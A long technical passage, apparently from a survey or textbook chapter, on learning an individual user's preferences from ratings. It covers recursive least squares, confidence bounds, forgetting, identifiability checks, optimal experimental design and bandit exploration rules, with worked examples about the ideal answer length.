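Notarnicola and colleagues rely on a classical result for large numbers of ratings. The sequence of features and ratings must be stationary (its statistical pattern doesn't change over time) and ergodic (averages over one long history settle at the values that pattern implies). The long-run average of φφᵀ, called Σ, must have an inverse, which it lacks if the outputs vary too little. The noise must have finite variance and average zero given everything that came before, so a bad mood that lasts for several ratings violates this second condition. If all of this holds and the noise is equally large for every output, √t(θ̂ − θ) approaches a normal distribution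 with mean zero and variance σ²Σ⁻¹, so the error of a correct formula shrinks at a rate of 1/√t.

The system chooses the outputs, so its behaviour determines whether the first two conditions hold. Notarnicola and colleagues assume that the best output eventually moves in a stationary way and never quite repeats, because outside costs keep changing. An assistant without such costs may try many lengths in its first week and then settle on one, and that sequence of lengths is neither stationary nor varied.

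Choosing outputs in response to ratings can also bias an estimate in small samples, even when the ratings themselves are unbiased. Suppose a long answer is worth three stars, and noise adds or removes one star with equal probability. The assistant shows one long answer. If the user gives it two stars, the assistant never shows another, and if the user gives it four, the assistant shows one more. The average rating for long answers is 2 after a first rating of two stars, and 3.5 in expectation after a first rating of four, so the expected estimate is 2.75 stars, below the true value of 3.

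Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, derived a margin of error that allows for such choices. They noted that several earlier papers had made mistakes by overlooking the dependence between past ratings and later outputs. Their result describes an ellipsoid around the ridge estimate that starts from zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy

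√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀR⁻¹(θ̂ − θ)] ≤ σ√(2 ln(D/δ)) + M/√η

after every rating, for as long as the ratings continue. D is the square root of the determinant of the starting R divided by the determinant of the current R, so it grows as the ratings reduce the uncertainty. M is an upper limit on the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), and the last term allows for the pull of the penalty. The noise must average zero given the past, and its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The outputs can follow any rule that uses only past information.

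*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, a companion paper by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), sets out the proof. Let N be the sum of εφ over the ratings so far, which is the noise that has entered the estimate, and let z be any fixed list of d numbers. The quantity

exp(zᵀN/σ − ½ zᵀAz)

starts at 1, where A is the sum of φφᵀ without the penalty. Each new rating multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most 1, whichever output the system has chosen. Averaging over all z, weighted by a normal distribution that matches the penalty, turns the quantity into exp(NᵀRN/2σ²)/D, which also starts at 1 and is never expected to rise. A positive quantity of this kind has a probability of at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ, a fact known as Ville's inequality. Solving for N gives the first term of the bound.

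The two approaches give very different margins after 20 ratings. Suppose the user in the worked example rates ten of the shortest answers and ten of the longest, with normal noise of 0.9 stars, R starting at 10·I and M = 5. The large-sample formula gives 95% margins of ±0.56 stars for the utility of the longest answer and ±0.79 for the slope. The ellipsoid gives ±1.60 and ±2.25. If the estimated slope is 1.5, the large-sample margin is narrow enough to conclude that the user prefers long answers, but the ellipsoid still includes users who prefer short ones. If the estimate stayed at 1.5, the ellipsoid would need about 50 ratings to exclude a slope of zero, while the large-sample formula would need six.

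Even the ±1.60 margin depends on the designer knowing how large the noise is and on extreme errors being rare. On a five-star scale, the error for a given output always lies in a range four stars wide, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that noise in such a range satisfies their condition with σ = 2. Using σ = 2 widens the margin for the longest answer to ±2.95 stars, which is hardly informative. A looser bound from 2008, as they restate it, would give a margin of more than 20 stars in the example with σ = 0.9.

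The large-sample margin is therefore the better measure of the uncertainty left after 20 ratings if the system fixed the sequence of outputs in advance and checks the result only once. It is unsafe as a stopping rule, because a system that checks the 95% interval after every rating and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will eventually find a preference in a user who has none. The ellipsoid remains valid however often the system checks it and however it chooses the outputs. After 20 ratings, the system can use the ellipsoid to choose what to show next or to avoid deciding too early, but it is too wide to describe one person's taste.

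### Preferences that change

Plain recursive least squares gives every rating the same weight, so each new rating tends to move the estimate less than the one before. If the formula for predicting ratings is just a constant, the hundredth rating moves the estimate by 1% of the prediction error. This is right for a fixed preference, but preferences can change. Someone who asked for long explanations while learning to program may want short ones a few months later, and the early ratings then no longer reflect what they want.

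A forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of old ratings. The system minimises the sum of λᵏ(y − φᵀθ̂)², where k is the number of ratings that have arrived since. Only the gain and the last line of the update change:

s = Rφ / (λ + φᵀRφ)

R ← (R − sφᵀR) / λ

Dividing by λ raises the uncertainty a little after each rating, which keeps the gain from shrinking to zero. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.9 gives an effective memory of ten ratings.

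An estimate with a shorter memory follows changes faster but averages out less noise. The table shows this for a formula with only a constant, noise of 0.9 stars and a long history of ratings. The fourth column gives the fraction of a sudden change that is still missing from the estimate ten ratings later. The last column gives the typical total error when the utility drifts steadily by 0.02 stars per rating.

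| λ | Effective memory | Error from noise | Sudden change not yet absorbed | Total error under drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 ratings | 0.30 stars | 11% | 0.31 stars |
| 0.9 | 10 ratings | 0.21 stars | 35% | 0.27 stars |
| 0.95 | 20 ratings | 0.14 stars | 60% | 0.41 stars |

At this rate of drift, λ = 0.9 is the best of the three. A formula with more weights needs a longer memory because noise causes more error in it. With three weights and λ = 0.9, the typical error from noise rises to about 0.36 stars.

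*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) derives a memory length for long histories. If d weights move a total distance B over T ratings, the memory should be about (dT/B)^(2/3) ratings. For three weights and 100 ratings, that is about 45 ratings if the total movement is 1 and about 18 if it is 4. The formula ignores constant factors and requires the designer to know B and T in advance, so it is only a rough guide for one user. It suggests that no forgetting is needed for a user with a dozen ratings and a slowly changing taste. Such a user may also take months to produce those ratings, in which case time is a better basis for forgetting than the number of ratings, since ten ratings could span a day or a year.

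Forgetting causes a problem when the outputs do not vary. If the assistant shows only the shortest answers, the ratings contain nothing about the slope, but the update still divides the slope's entry in R by λ each time. After 20 ratings with λ = 0.9, the entry is more than eight times its starting value, and the first long answer has far more influence on the slope than the designer intended. Russac and colleagues prevent this by restoring the part of the penalty that forgetting removes:

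A ← λA + φφᵀ + (1 − λ)I/η

The system then has to invert A again after each rating, which is trivial for a few weights.

When a user's preference changes, the current weights can also lie outside the ellipsoid, even if noise is small, because its centre is a weighted average that includes old preferences. Russac and colleagues handled this by treating the lag as a separate bias. They also claimed that the ellipsoid for discounted ratings holds at all times at once when the weights are fixed. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (Wu, 2026) shows that this claim is false, using the counterexample of a user with a constant utility of zero and normal noise. With forgetting, new noise keeps arriving as old noise fades, so the estimate never settles. The claimed bound stops growing, and the estimate eventually crosses it with probability one.

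The original bound holds at any single time chosen in advance. To make it hold at all times, Wu's correction replaces δ after t ratings with δ/[2t(1 + ln t)²], and these values add up to at most δ. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.9, this makes the noise part of the margin 39% wider after 20 ratings. Spreading δ evenly over 20 planned ratings makes it 20% wider. The mistake has little practical effect on histories this short. In Wu's counterexample with λ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1, the probability of crossing the original 95% bound within 20 ratings is at most about 3%. The mistake matters more for systems that run for thousands of rounds and for the proofs that rely on the claim.

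*Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) lists other ways to forget old ratings: a sliding window, which uses only the most recent ratings, and regular restarts. A sliding window requires the system to store ratings, which is easy for one user. Restarts are wasteful when ratings are scarce, because they discard everything the system has learned about the user.

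### Outputs that change the preference

So far the preference has changed for reasons of its own. The outputs may also change it, as when a user grows used to detailed answers and starts to miss the detail elsewhere. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, studied a model of this process. A list p describes the user's taste and a list q describes an output, both scaled to length 1. The rating is pᵀq, from −1 for complete dislike to 1 for a perfect match. After each output the taste changes to

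p + a(pᵀq)q

scaled back to length 1, where a is the strength of the effect. Users therefore move towards outputs they like and away from outputs they dislike.

Each time the system shows the same output again, the tangent of the angle between p and q shrinks by a factor of 1 + a. A user who starts at 60 degrees gives a rating of 0.5. With a = 0.1, the rating rises to 0.83 after 10 showings and 0.97 after 20, even though the system has learned nothing and the output was only a moderate match for the user's original taste.

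This makes low regret almost trivial to achieve when regret is measured against the highest possible rating. If a system keeps showing any one output whose initial rating is positive, its total regret stays below a constant. Dean and Morgenstern also give a procedure for finding such an output when the system knows nothing about the user. The system shows one of two opposite outputs several times and keeps it if the ratings add up to a positive number. For an initial match of 0.5, noise of 0.45 on the scale from −1 to 1 and 100 rounds, the procedure needs four ratings according to their formula. Rising ratings are therefore weak evidence that a system has estimated a preference well.

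If the outputs change a user's taste, recursive least squares without forgetting averages the old and new tastes and describes neither accurately. With forgetting, the estimate follows the new taste, which helps to predict the next rating. But forgetting also discounts the earliest ratings, which contain the most information about what the user wanted before the system had any influence. The choice of the forgetting factor λ therefore depends partly on whether the designer wants to serve the user's original preference or the current one.

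Dean and Morgenstern propose keeping a user's taste where it started as a goal in itself. Always showing the available output closest to that taste fails because the user drifts towards it. Alternating at random between outputs on different sides of the original taste can work. For example, if two outputs lie 30 degrees to either side and each is shown half the time, their pulls balance at the original taste, and any small departure from it tends to shrink. The proof assumes that users become less impressionable over time. Even with the most favourable constants, its limit on the remaining drift is uninformative for roughly the first 87 outputs, so it is of little use for short histories.

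To balance the pulls in this way, the designer must know the user's original taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that if the outputs vary in every direction and the ratings contain no noise, no other starting taste close to the true one would produce the same ratings. They leave noisy ratings to future work. The calculation also requires the designer to know the rule by which tastes change, including a. Dean and Morgenstern took their rule from models of opinion polarisation and did not test it on users. They also cite evidence that people tire of recommendations that are too similar, which would push the taste in the opposite direction. A system with the wrong rule could misclassify boredom as an original dislike. Forgetting works without such a rule and can track either kind of change, but it does not show whether the outputs caused the change.

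## Checking that the data can determine the parameters

Recursive least squares estimates every weight, even when the ratings cannot determine them all. The starting guess then supplies whatever the ratings leave undetermined, and the estimate doesn't show where this has happened. The designer therefore has to check separately whether the ratings can determine every weight. With star ratings, the designer can do this before the user rates anything, because the check uses only the matrix A, the sum of φφᵀ over the outputs to be rated, which depends on the outputs' features but not on their ratings.

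### The rank condition

Suppose the user rates the same few outputs so often that the noise averages out. The ratings then determine only the value of φᵀθ for each of those outputs. If some nonzero v has φᵀv = 0 for all of them, then θ and θ + v predict the same ratings, and more ratings of these outputs can't distinguish them. The data identify θ only if no such v exists, that is, if the feature vectors of the rated outputs span all d dimensions. Equivalently, A must have rank d, which makes it invertible.

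This takes at least d different outputs, however often the user rates each one. For the quadratic in answer length, any three different lengths are enough. With more features, d different outputs may not be enough. A quadratic in length x₁ and formality x₂, for example, has six weights. If the assistant tries five lengths at medium formality and five levels of formality at medium length, the product (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) is zero for every output, so the ratings can't show whether the user likes long answers only when they are informal. Adding one long, informal answer would let the ratings determine all six weights.

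Features of AI outputs tend to be correlated. If an assistant always adds one example per 200 words, length and number of examples are proportional, and the ratings determine only their combined effect. To separate the two effects, the assistant has to write some long answers without examples.

The changing outside costs that Notarnicola and colleagues rely on do not guarantee that the outputs vary enough to determine the parameters. In their simulation, which has three features, the costs all swing back and forth in nearly the same direction, so after the early rounds the outputs should stay close to a straight line. A quadratic along a line has only three weights, so such outputs determine three combinations of the full quadratic's ten weights well and the rest poorly. The average regret could still settle at a constant level, as it did, because low regret only requires accurate predictions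 near the line.

### Two curves through the same ratings

Let a user's ratings average 3 stars for the shortest answers and 4.5 for the longest, with nothing in between. The feature vectors of these two lengths are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which span two of the three directions. The missing direction is (0, 1, −1). Adding c times this vector to the weights adds c(x − x²) to the utility, which is zero at both ends. Two of the curves that fit are

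3 + 1.5x and 3 + 5.5x − 4x²

The straight line is highest at x = 1 and the bent curve at x = 0.69. If the user's utility is the bent curve, sending the longest answers loses 0.39 stars per answer. If it is the straight line, sending answers of length 0.69 loses 0.47 stars per answer.

The two curves predict 3.75 and 4.75 stars for an answer of length 0.5, so rating such an answer helps tell them apart. But the one-star gap is only slightly larger than the noise in a single rating, 0.9 stars. Even if both end averages were exact, picking the curve closer to the new rating would be wrong 29% of the time. The error rate falls to 13% with four ratings at length 0.5 and to 5% with nine.

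In practice the end averages contain noise too. The evidence for a bend is the average rating at 0.5 minus the mean of the two end averages. If m ratings are in the middle and s are split equally between the ends, this difference has variance σ²(1/m + 1/s). For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when m equals s, so the best split of twelve ratings is six in the middle and three at each end. The typical error is then 0.52 stars, about half the gap between the curves.

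### Directions that are nearly undetermined

Three different lengths satisfy the rank condition even if they are almost equal, but the estimate is then nearly useless. The eigenvalues of A measure how well the ratings determine the parameters. For a unit vector v, vᵀAv is the sum of (φᵀv)² over the rated outputs and measures how much information the ratings contain about that direction. The eigenvectors of A are d perpendicular directions whose estimation errors are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the amount of information about its direction. Without a prior, the estimate has a typical error of σ/√μ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ. If μ is zero, the ratings contain no information about that direction.

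The table compares three ways of spreading twelve ratings equally, with noise of 0.9 stars.

| Lengths rated | Smallest eigenvalue of A | Typical error in that direction | Largest typical error in predicted utility, any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.00016 | 71 | 20 stars |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.081 | 3.2 | 0.45 stars |

The narrow set passes the rank test, but its ratings are about 500 times less informative in the weakest direction than those of the wide set. The narrow set would need about 6,000 ratings to match the wide set in that direction. More ratings can in principle make up for small eigenvalues, but users click too rarely to provide enough of them.

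### Parameters that no data could separate

Sometimes the gap comes from the way the designer wrote the model. Notarnicola and colleagues describe an output with n features by a constant, the n features, and every product of two features divided by two. For two features the list is

(1, x₁, x₂, x₁²/2, x₁x₂/2, x₂x₁/2, x₂²/2)

The fifth and sixth entries are always equal, so the data can't determine how the effect of x₁x₂ divides between their two weights. With n features, the list has 1 + n + n² entries, of which n(n − 1)/2 are duplicates. Three features give 13 entries but only 10 distinct weights, and ten features give 111 entries but only 66. The long-run average of φφᵀ is therefore singular whenever there are two or more features, whichever outputs the system shows. The cited large-sample result requires this matrix to be invertible, so in those cases it applies only after the duplicates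 are merged.

The slip is harmless for the algorithm because the dissatisfaction depends only on the sum of the two weights. After each update, the algorithm replaces both weights with their average, which leaves the sum, and so every prediction, unchanged. Averaging also makes the matrix of product weights symmetric, as the algorithm's formula for the slope of the dissatisfaction assumes, so the slope is calculated correctly. In exact arithmetic, averaging changes nothing because both weights start at zero and receive identical corrections.

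An undetermined direction v affects predictions only if φᵀv is nonzero for some output the system might show. For the duplicated products, φᵀv is zero for every possible output. In the two-curve example, it is zero only at the ends, so the predictions for every length in between are undetermined too.

Factorised models contain a larger redundancy of the harmless kind. If φ is the list of J shared scores and w the user's weights, then for any invertible J × J matrix Q,

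wᵀφ = (wᵀQ⁻¹)(Qφ)

so the scores Qφ with the weights wᵀQ⁻¹ give the same predictions. Take the shared functions x for thoroughness and −x² for tedium, with a user whose weights are 5 and 6. Replacing the first function by x − x², the sum of the two, changes the weights to 5 and 1. The user's weight on tedium has dropped from 6 to 1, though neither the tedium function nor any prediction has changed. After retraining the shared functions, a designer therefore has to refit every user's stored weights.

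Shenfeld and colleagues found that this freedom made training unstable, with either the scores or the weights tending to become very large. Their penalty on large weights helped, but it can't determine the scale, because dividing all weights by ten and multiplying all scores by ten lowers the penalty without changing any prediction.

In PRISM, different participants judged different prompts, so the table of users and response pairs has almost no overlap between its rows. If each pair has only one judgement, the table alone provides little basis for separating the pair's quality from the participant's taste. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore added simulated judgements to bring each prompt to 50. Once the shared functions are fixed, each new user's comparisons have to span the J directions, which is the ordinary rank condition.

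### Choosing informative outputs

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose measurements so that estimates are as precise as possible. For least squares with equal noise, precision depends only on σ and A, so a designer can choose which outputs the user rates by optimising a summary of A. D-optimality maximises the determinant of A, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the weights. A-optimality minimises the sum of the variances of the individual weights, which is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of A⁻¹. G-optimality minimises the largest variance of any prediction.

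*An extended Generalised Variance, with Applications* (2014) reports that, for a quadratic in one feature that runs from −1 to 1, the D-optimal and A-optimal designs both use only the two ends and the midpoint. The D-optimal design puts a third of the ratings at each point, while the A-optimal design puts half at the midpoint and a quarter at each end. The choice of criterion matters little here, since the A-optimal design is 94% as efficient by the D-criterion. Rescaling a feature does not change which design is D-optimal, so if answer length is measured from 0 to 1, the D-optimal design has equal numbers of ratings at 0, 0.5 and 1. The A-optimal design does depend on the units, and on this scale it puts 32% of the ratings at 0, 49% at 0.5 and 19% at 1.

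Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a D-optimal design is also G-optimal. The average variance of the predictions for the rated outputs is always σ²d/t, so the worst variance over all outputs can't be lower, and a D-optimal design achieves exactly this value. This explains the 0.45 stars in the last row of the table. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) chooses comparisons by computing a D-optimal design, using the theorem to limit the worst-case variance.

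A system can also apply D-optimality one output at a time. A new rating multiplies the determinant of A by

1 + φᵀRφ

where R is the inverse of A, so the best next output is the one whose predicted utility is most uncertain. If the noise and the prior are normal, half the logarithm of this factor is the expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about θ. In the two-curve example, with many ratings at both ends, the uncertainty is greatest where x − x² is largest, which is at length 0.5.

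The information from a comparison is harder to calculate because it depends on the unknown weights. If the user will almost certainly prefer one response, the answer provides little information. Shenfeld and colleagues use the current estimate of the weights to calculate the information, find the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, and generate two responses that differ along it. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way matched the accuracy of more than 40 random ones. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead collects a batch of candidate comparisons and uses D-optimality to pick the informative ones, so a person doesn't have to give feedback in every round.

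An informative output is of no use if the user doesn't rate it. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, multiply the expected information gain by the estimated probability of an answer. They studied surveys of whole populations, in which questions with many options are informative but tiring, and tested the method only in simulations. The same idea applies to a single user. If a rating of a long answer would be worth twice as much as one of a medium answer, but the user rates one long answer in ten and one medium answer in four, the medium answer is the better choice. (Missing ratings can also make the rated outputs less varied than the shown ones.)

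Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D- and G-optimality reduce uncertainty everywhere, even where the preferred response is already clear. Suppose one response has an estimated advantage of 2 stars over another, with a margin of error of 0.6, while in a second pair the advantage is 0.1 stars, with a margin of 0.2. G-optimality concentrates on the first pair because its margin is wider, although its winner is hardly in doubt. Zhao and Jun divide the margin by the size of the true advantage, which gives priority to the near-tie. This suits their goal of predicting the winner of every pair, but it suits an assistant less well, because choosing the worse of two responses that differ by 0.1 stars gives the user a response only 0.1 stars worse.

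### Tests on generative models

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) uses experimental design to learn which images a person likes. The system, ED-PBRL, builds prompts for an image generator in six steps, choosing a phrase for the subject, then phrases for style, lighting and so on. At each step the user picks the best of four images. The system chooses the phrases before it has any feedback, so it treats all four images as equally likely to win. It uses V-design, a variant of A-optimality that minimises the error in chosen combinations of the weights. Here those combinations are the differences between phrases of the same type. Schacht and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the estimated weights is at most a constant times the inverse of the information matrix, so increasing the information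 lowers this limit.

In the main test, a language model played users with ten different tastes, such as noir or watercolour. After 50 rounds of six choices, the fitted weights predicted 60.4% of held-out choices with designed prompts and 51.1% with random ones, where guessing scores 25%. Designed prompts did worse for three of the ten tastes, by 23 points for forest images. Treating the ten tastes as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the average gain of about −3 to 21 points. The comparison is also flawed because each method's held-out choices came from its own prompts. If the designed prompts produced images that differed more, the choices between them may have been easier to predict. Schacht and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate simulation with known weights and the same test prompts for both methods, and the designed prompts again led to better estimates.

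The model has 768 weights. One choice among four images provides information about at most three directions in weight space, so with fewer than 43 rounds the rank condition must fail, and the penalty on large weights has to determine the remaining directions. Accuracy nevertheless stayed near 60% with as few as ten rounds of designed prompts, so some of the model's predictions were useful even though the data were far from identifying its weights.

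*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, an algorithm that looks for the best response in a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images, without trying to identify θ. It maintains the set of all weights that are compatible with the user's choices so far. In each round, the user chooses between the response that the current estimate ranks highest and the one that could beat it by the widest margin under any weights in the set. The algorithm stops when that margin is small enough.

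UserAlign needs fewer comparisons because it assumes that every choice is free of error. Each choice then rules out all weights that would have predicted the opposite, which shrinks the set of possible weights much faster than allowing for a statistical margin of error would. But a single mistaken choice can permanently rule out the true weights. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences within a short session, but this is doubtful over longer periods. The small retest after three days, mentioned earlier, is consistent with a 20% chance of error in each choice. At that rate, the chance of ten correct choices in a row is 11%.

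Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half chose as a described character would, and half followed their own taste. At the end, participants compared the selected response with the model's default response. The table gives the share who preferred the selected response, for UserAlign and for a method that shows random pairs and then fits the weights.

| Task | Comparisons | Taste | UserAlign | Random pairs |
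|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | Character's | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Food advice | 10 | Character's | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Food advice | 5 | Own | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food advice | 10 | Own | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | Character's | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Images | 20 | Character's | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images | 10 | Own | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | Own | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Responses drawn at random from the pool beat the default only 42% to 47% of the time, so a few comparisons clearly help. The advantage of choosing the pairs well is less certain. Each figure comes from 120 people, so the differences have standard errors of about five percentage points. For people who followed their own taste, this advantage after the full number of comparisons is 1.8 standard errors for food and well within the noise for images.

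The text features have 64 dimensions, so ten comparisons leave at least 54 directions undetermined. The image features have 512, so twenty comparisons leave at least 492 undetermined. UserAlign can still find a good response because it only has to rank a few candidates. But the result may not carry over to another question, and Pădurean and colleagues start over with each question.

### Checks to run

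Before calculating eigenvalues, the designer should merge duplicate features and scale the rest to similar ranges. The calculation should use only the outputs the user rated, without the prior. A starting matrix of 10·I adds 0.1 to every eigenvalue of A, which is more than the 0.081 that twelve well-spread ratings supplied in the table, so it would hide an eigenvalue of zero. For thumbs and comparisons, each term φφᵀ also needs a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one of the two answers. If an eigenvalue is small, the entries of its eigenvector show which features the ratings do not separate.

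The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, summarises how uneven the information is. It is about 230 for outputs of lengths 0, 0.5 and 1, and about 89,000 for lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. These values depend on the units. With length measured on a scale from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the same outputs give about 10 and 3,400. The condition number is useful for comparing sets of outputs on one scale, so no fixed threshold separates good sets from bad ones. When calculated without a prior, the prediction error σ√(φᵀRφ) for each output that the assistant might show does not depend on the units.

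Another check is to refit the same ratings from different starting weights. Suppose the user's true utility is 3 + 5.5x − 4x² and the assistant has many ratings at lengths 0 and 1. One fit starts from zero and the other from the weights 3.4, 4 and −5, both with R = 10·I. The table shows how both fits change as ratings averaging 4.75 stars arrive at length 0.5.

| Ratings at length 0.5 | Best length, starting from zero | Best length, starting from (3.4, 4, −5) | Gap between predictions at 0.5 |
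|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.13 stars |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 stars |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.50 stars |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.30 stars |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.11 stars |

Without ratings in the middle, the two fits disagree however many ratings arrive at the ends. After a single rating at 0.5, the data satisfy the rank condition, but the length the assistant considers best still depends on the starting weights. When two fits disagree, a good output to show next is the one on which their predictions differ most.

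## Choosing the next output and bounding the regret

A rating of the output on which two fits disagree most is informative, but the user may not like that output. In ordinary use, an assistant has to balance the information from a rating against the quality of the answer, and it must do so again after every update of the weights.

### Rules for the next choice

Greedy choice shows the output with the highest predicted utility, φ(x)ᵀθ̂. Upper-confidence choice adds a bonus for uncertainty and shows the output with the highest value of

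φ(x)ᵀθ̂ + cσ√(φ(x)ᵀRφ(x))

where R is the matrix from recursive least squares, so the bonus is c times the margin of error of the prediction. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li, Chu and colleagues used for Yahoo's front page, keeps c fixed. OFUL (optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits), which Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed, replaces cσ with the radius of their confidence ellipsoid. The score is then the highest utility that the output would have under any weights in the ellipsoid.

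Thompson sampling explores by random draws instead of a bonus. It draws a set of weights from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²R, then shows the output that would be best if those weights were true. When the estimate is more uncertain, the draws vary more, and so do the outputs.

In one example, the assistant has many ratings of the shortest and longest answers, averaging 3 and 4.5 stars, and none in between. If it started from zero weights with R = 10·I, its estimate is 3 + 0.75x + 0.75x², and the margin of error at length x is 2.01(x − x²) stars for noise of 0.9 stars. The table shows the answer each rule picks next and how much that answer loses under each of the two curves that fit the ratings.

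| Rule | Length shown next | Loss if utility is 3 + 5.5x − 4x² | Loss if utility is 3 + 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Upper confidence, c = 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Upper confidence, c = 2 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Upper confidence, c = 5 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Most uncertain output | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Thompson sampling shows the longest answer in 87% of draws and a length between 0.5 and 1 in the other 13%, so it first tries an intermediate length after about eight answers on average.

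With c = 1, the upper-confidence rule makes the same choice as the greedy rule and keeps making it, because ratings of the longest answer don't reduce the uncertainty about the lengths in between. In this example, c has to exceed about 1.1 for the two rules to choose differently. OFUL avoids the problem because its radius grows slowly with the number of ratings and, at 95% confidence, is at least 2.4σ from the start.

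### How greedy choice stops learning

Greedy choice never recovers in this example. The features of the longest answer are (1, 1, 1), so each rating of it changes the weights on x and x² by the same amount. Those weights started equal, so they stay equal, and the fitted curve can't bend downwards while long answers get higher ratings than short ones. This is incomplete learning, in which the system settles on a wrong choice because that choice produces no data that could correct it.

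If the user's utility is 3 + 5.5x − 4x², always showing x = 1 loses 0.39 stars per answer, or 39 stars over 100 answers. Three trials at x = 0.5 lose 0.42 stars in all. Afterward, noise would still make the assistant pick the wrong curve 17% of the time, but the trials lose very little compared with what they can save.

Whether trials reduce regret depends on how many answers will follow. Suppose the two curves are equally likely beforehand, and after the trials the assistant always shows the best length for the curve closer to the ratings. Over 100 answers, the expected loss is 19.5 stars with no trials, 8.3 with three and 5.9 with nine. Over 12 answers, it is 2.3 with no trials, 1.8 with one and 4.1 with nine. These figures assume that the user rates every trial. The assistant learns only from rated answers, but every answer it shows counts toward the regret. If the user rates one answer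 in four, getting three ratings at x = 0.5 takes about twelve answers, which lose 1.7 stars under the bent curve and 9 under the straight line.

Noise alone can cause incomplete learning, even when the first observations are varied enough to determine every weight. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1982 for a controller that chooses an input x to bring a noisy output, with mean a + bx, to a target. After each observation, the controller refits the line by least squares and chooses the input within a permitted range whose predicted output is closest to the target. With positive probability, the inputs get stuck at an end of the range although the right input lies inside it. Den Boer and Zwart showed in 2014 that a seller who refits a demand curve after each sale and charges the price that looks most profitable can get stuck in the same way.

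They forbid prices too close to the average of past prices, with a forbidden interval that shrinks over time. A rough calculation shows how fast it should shrink. Suppose that output t differs from the average by about t^(−1/4). Near a smooth peak, the loss grows with the square of the deviation, so the loss in round t is about t^(−1/2), and the total over T rounds is about 2√T. The information about the slope is proportional to the sum of the squared deviations, so it grows as √t. The squared error in the estimated best output then shrinks as 1/√t, which adds another loss of order √T over T rounds. Smaller deviations would reduce the first loss but increase the second, and larger deviations would do the opposite.

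Keskin and Zeevi, also in 2014, proved that no pricing rule can achieve regret of lower order than √T when the seller knows nothing about a linear demand curve. If the seller already knows the expected demand at one price, the order falls to ln T. Only the slope of the line is then unknown, and every price other than the known one provides information about it. An assistant would be in a similar position if it already knew the utility of a standard answer for this user.

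Greedy choice can also work well when the features vary for reasons outside the assistant's control. *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of results in which small random changes to the available options make greedy algorithms nearly optimal without deliberate exploration. The topics of a user's requests may provide such variation for features that depend on the topic, but answer length doesn't vary this way because the assistant sets it.

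### What a regret bound guarantees

The regret bound for OFUL follows from its optimism. Suppose the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, whose radius is β. The score of the best output is then at least as high as its true utility, and the output that the system shows has a score at least as high as that. So the loss in the round is at most the gap between the shown output's score and its true utility, which is no more than

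2β√(φᵀRφ)

A large loss therefore requires a large uncertainty, and rating the output reduces that uncertainty. Each rating multiplies the determinant of A by 1 + φᵀRφ. If the features are bounded, the determinant grows no faster than about T^d, so the sum of φᵀRφ over T rounds, with each term capped at 1, is at most of order d ln T. The cap is valid because no single loss can exceed the range of utilities. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots is at most of order √(T · d ln T). Multiplying this by the radius β, which is of order √(d ln T), gives a total regret of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

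This bound divided by T falls towards zero as T grows, so the system eventually shows outputs nearly as good as the best. But with d = 10 weights, T = 100 rounds and utilities between 0 and 1, d√T is 100, and even a system that showed the worst output every time would have a regret of at most 100. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds d².

Those omitted factors are large. For the three-weight quadratic in answer length, with stars rescaled to run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.9 stars becomes 0.225. If R starts at 10·I, the full bound at 95% confidence is 219 for 100 rounds, even if the designer knows the length of the true weight vector. The bound falls below the worst possible regret only after about 700 rated answers. The rule may perform far better than the bound, because the bound has to hold for the least favourable weights and outputs. Designers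 with a few dozen ratings have to compare rules by simulating plausible users.

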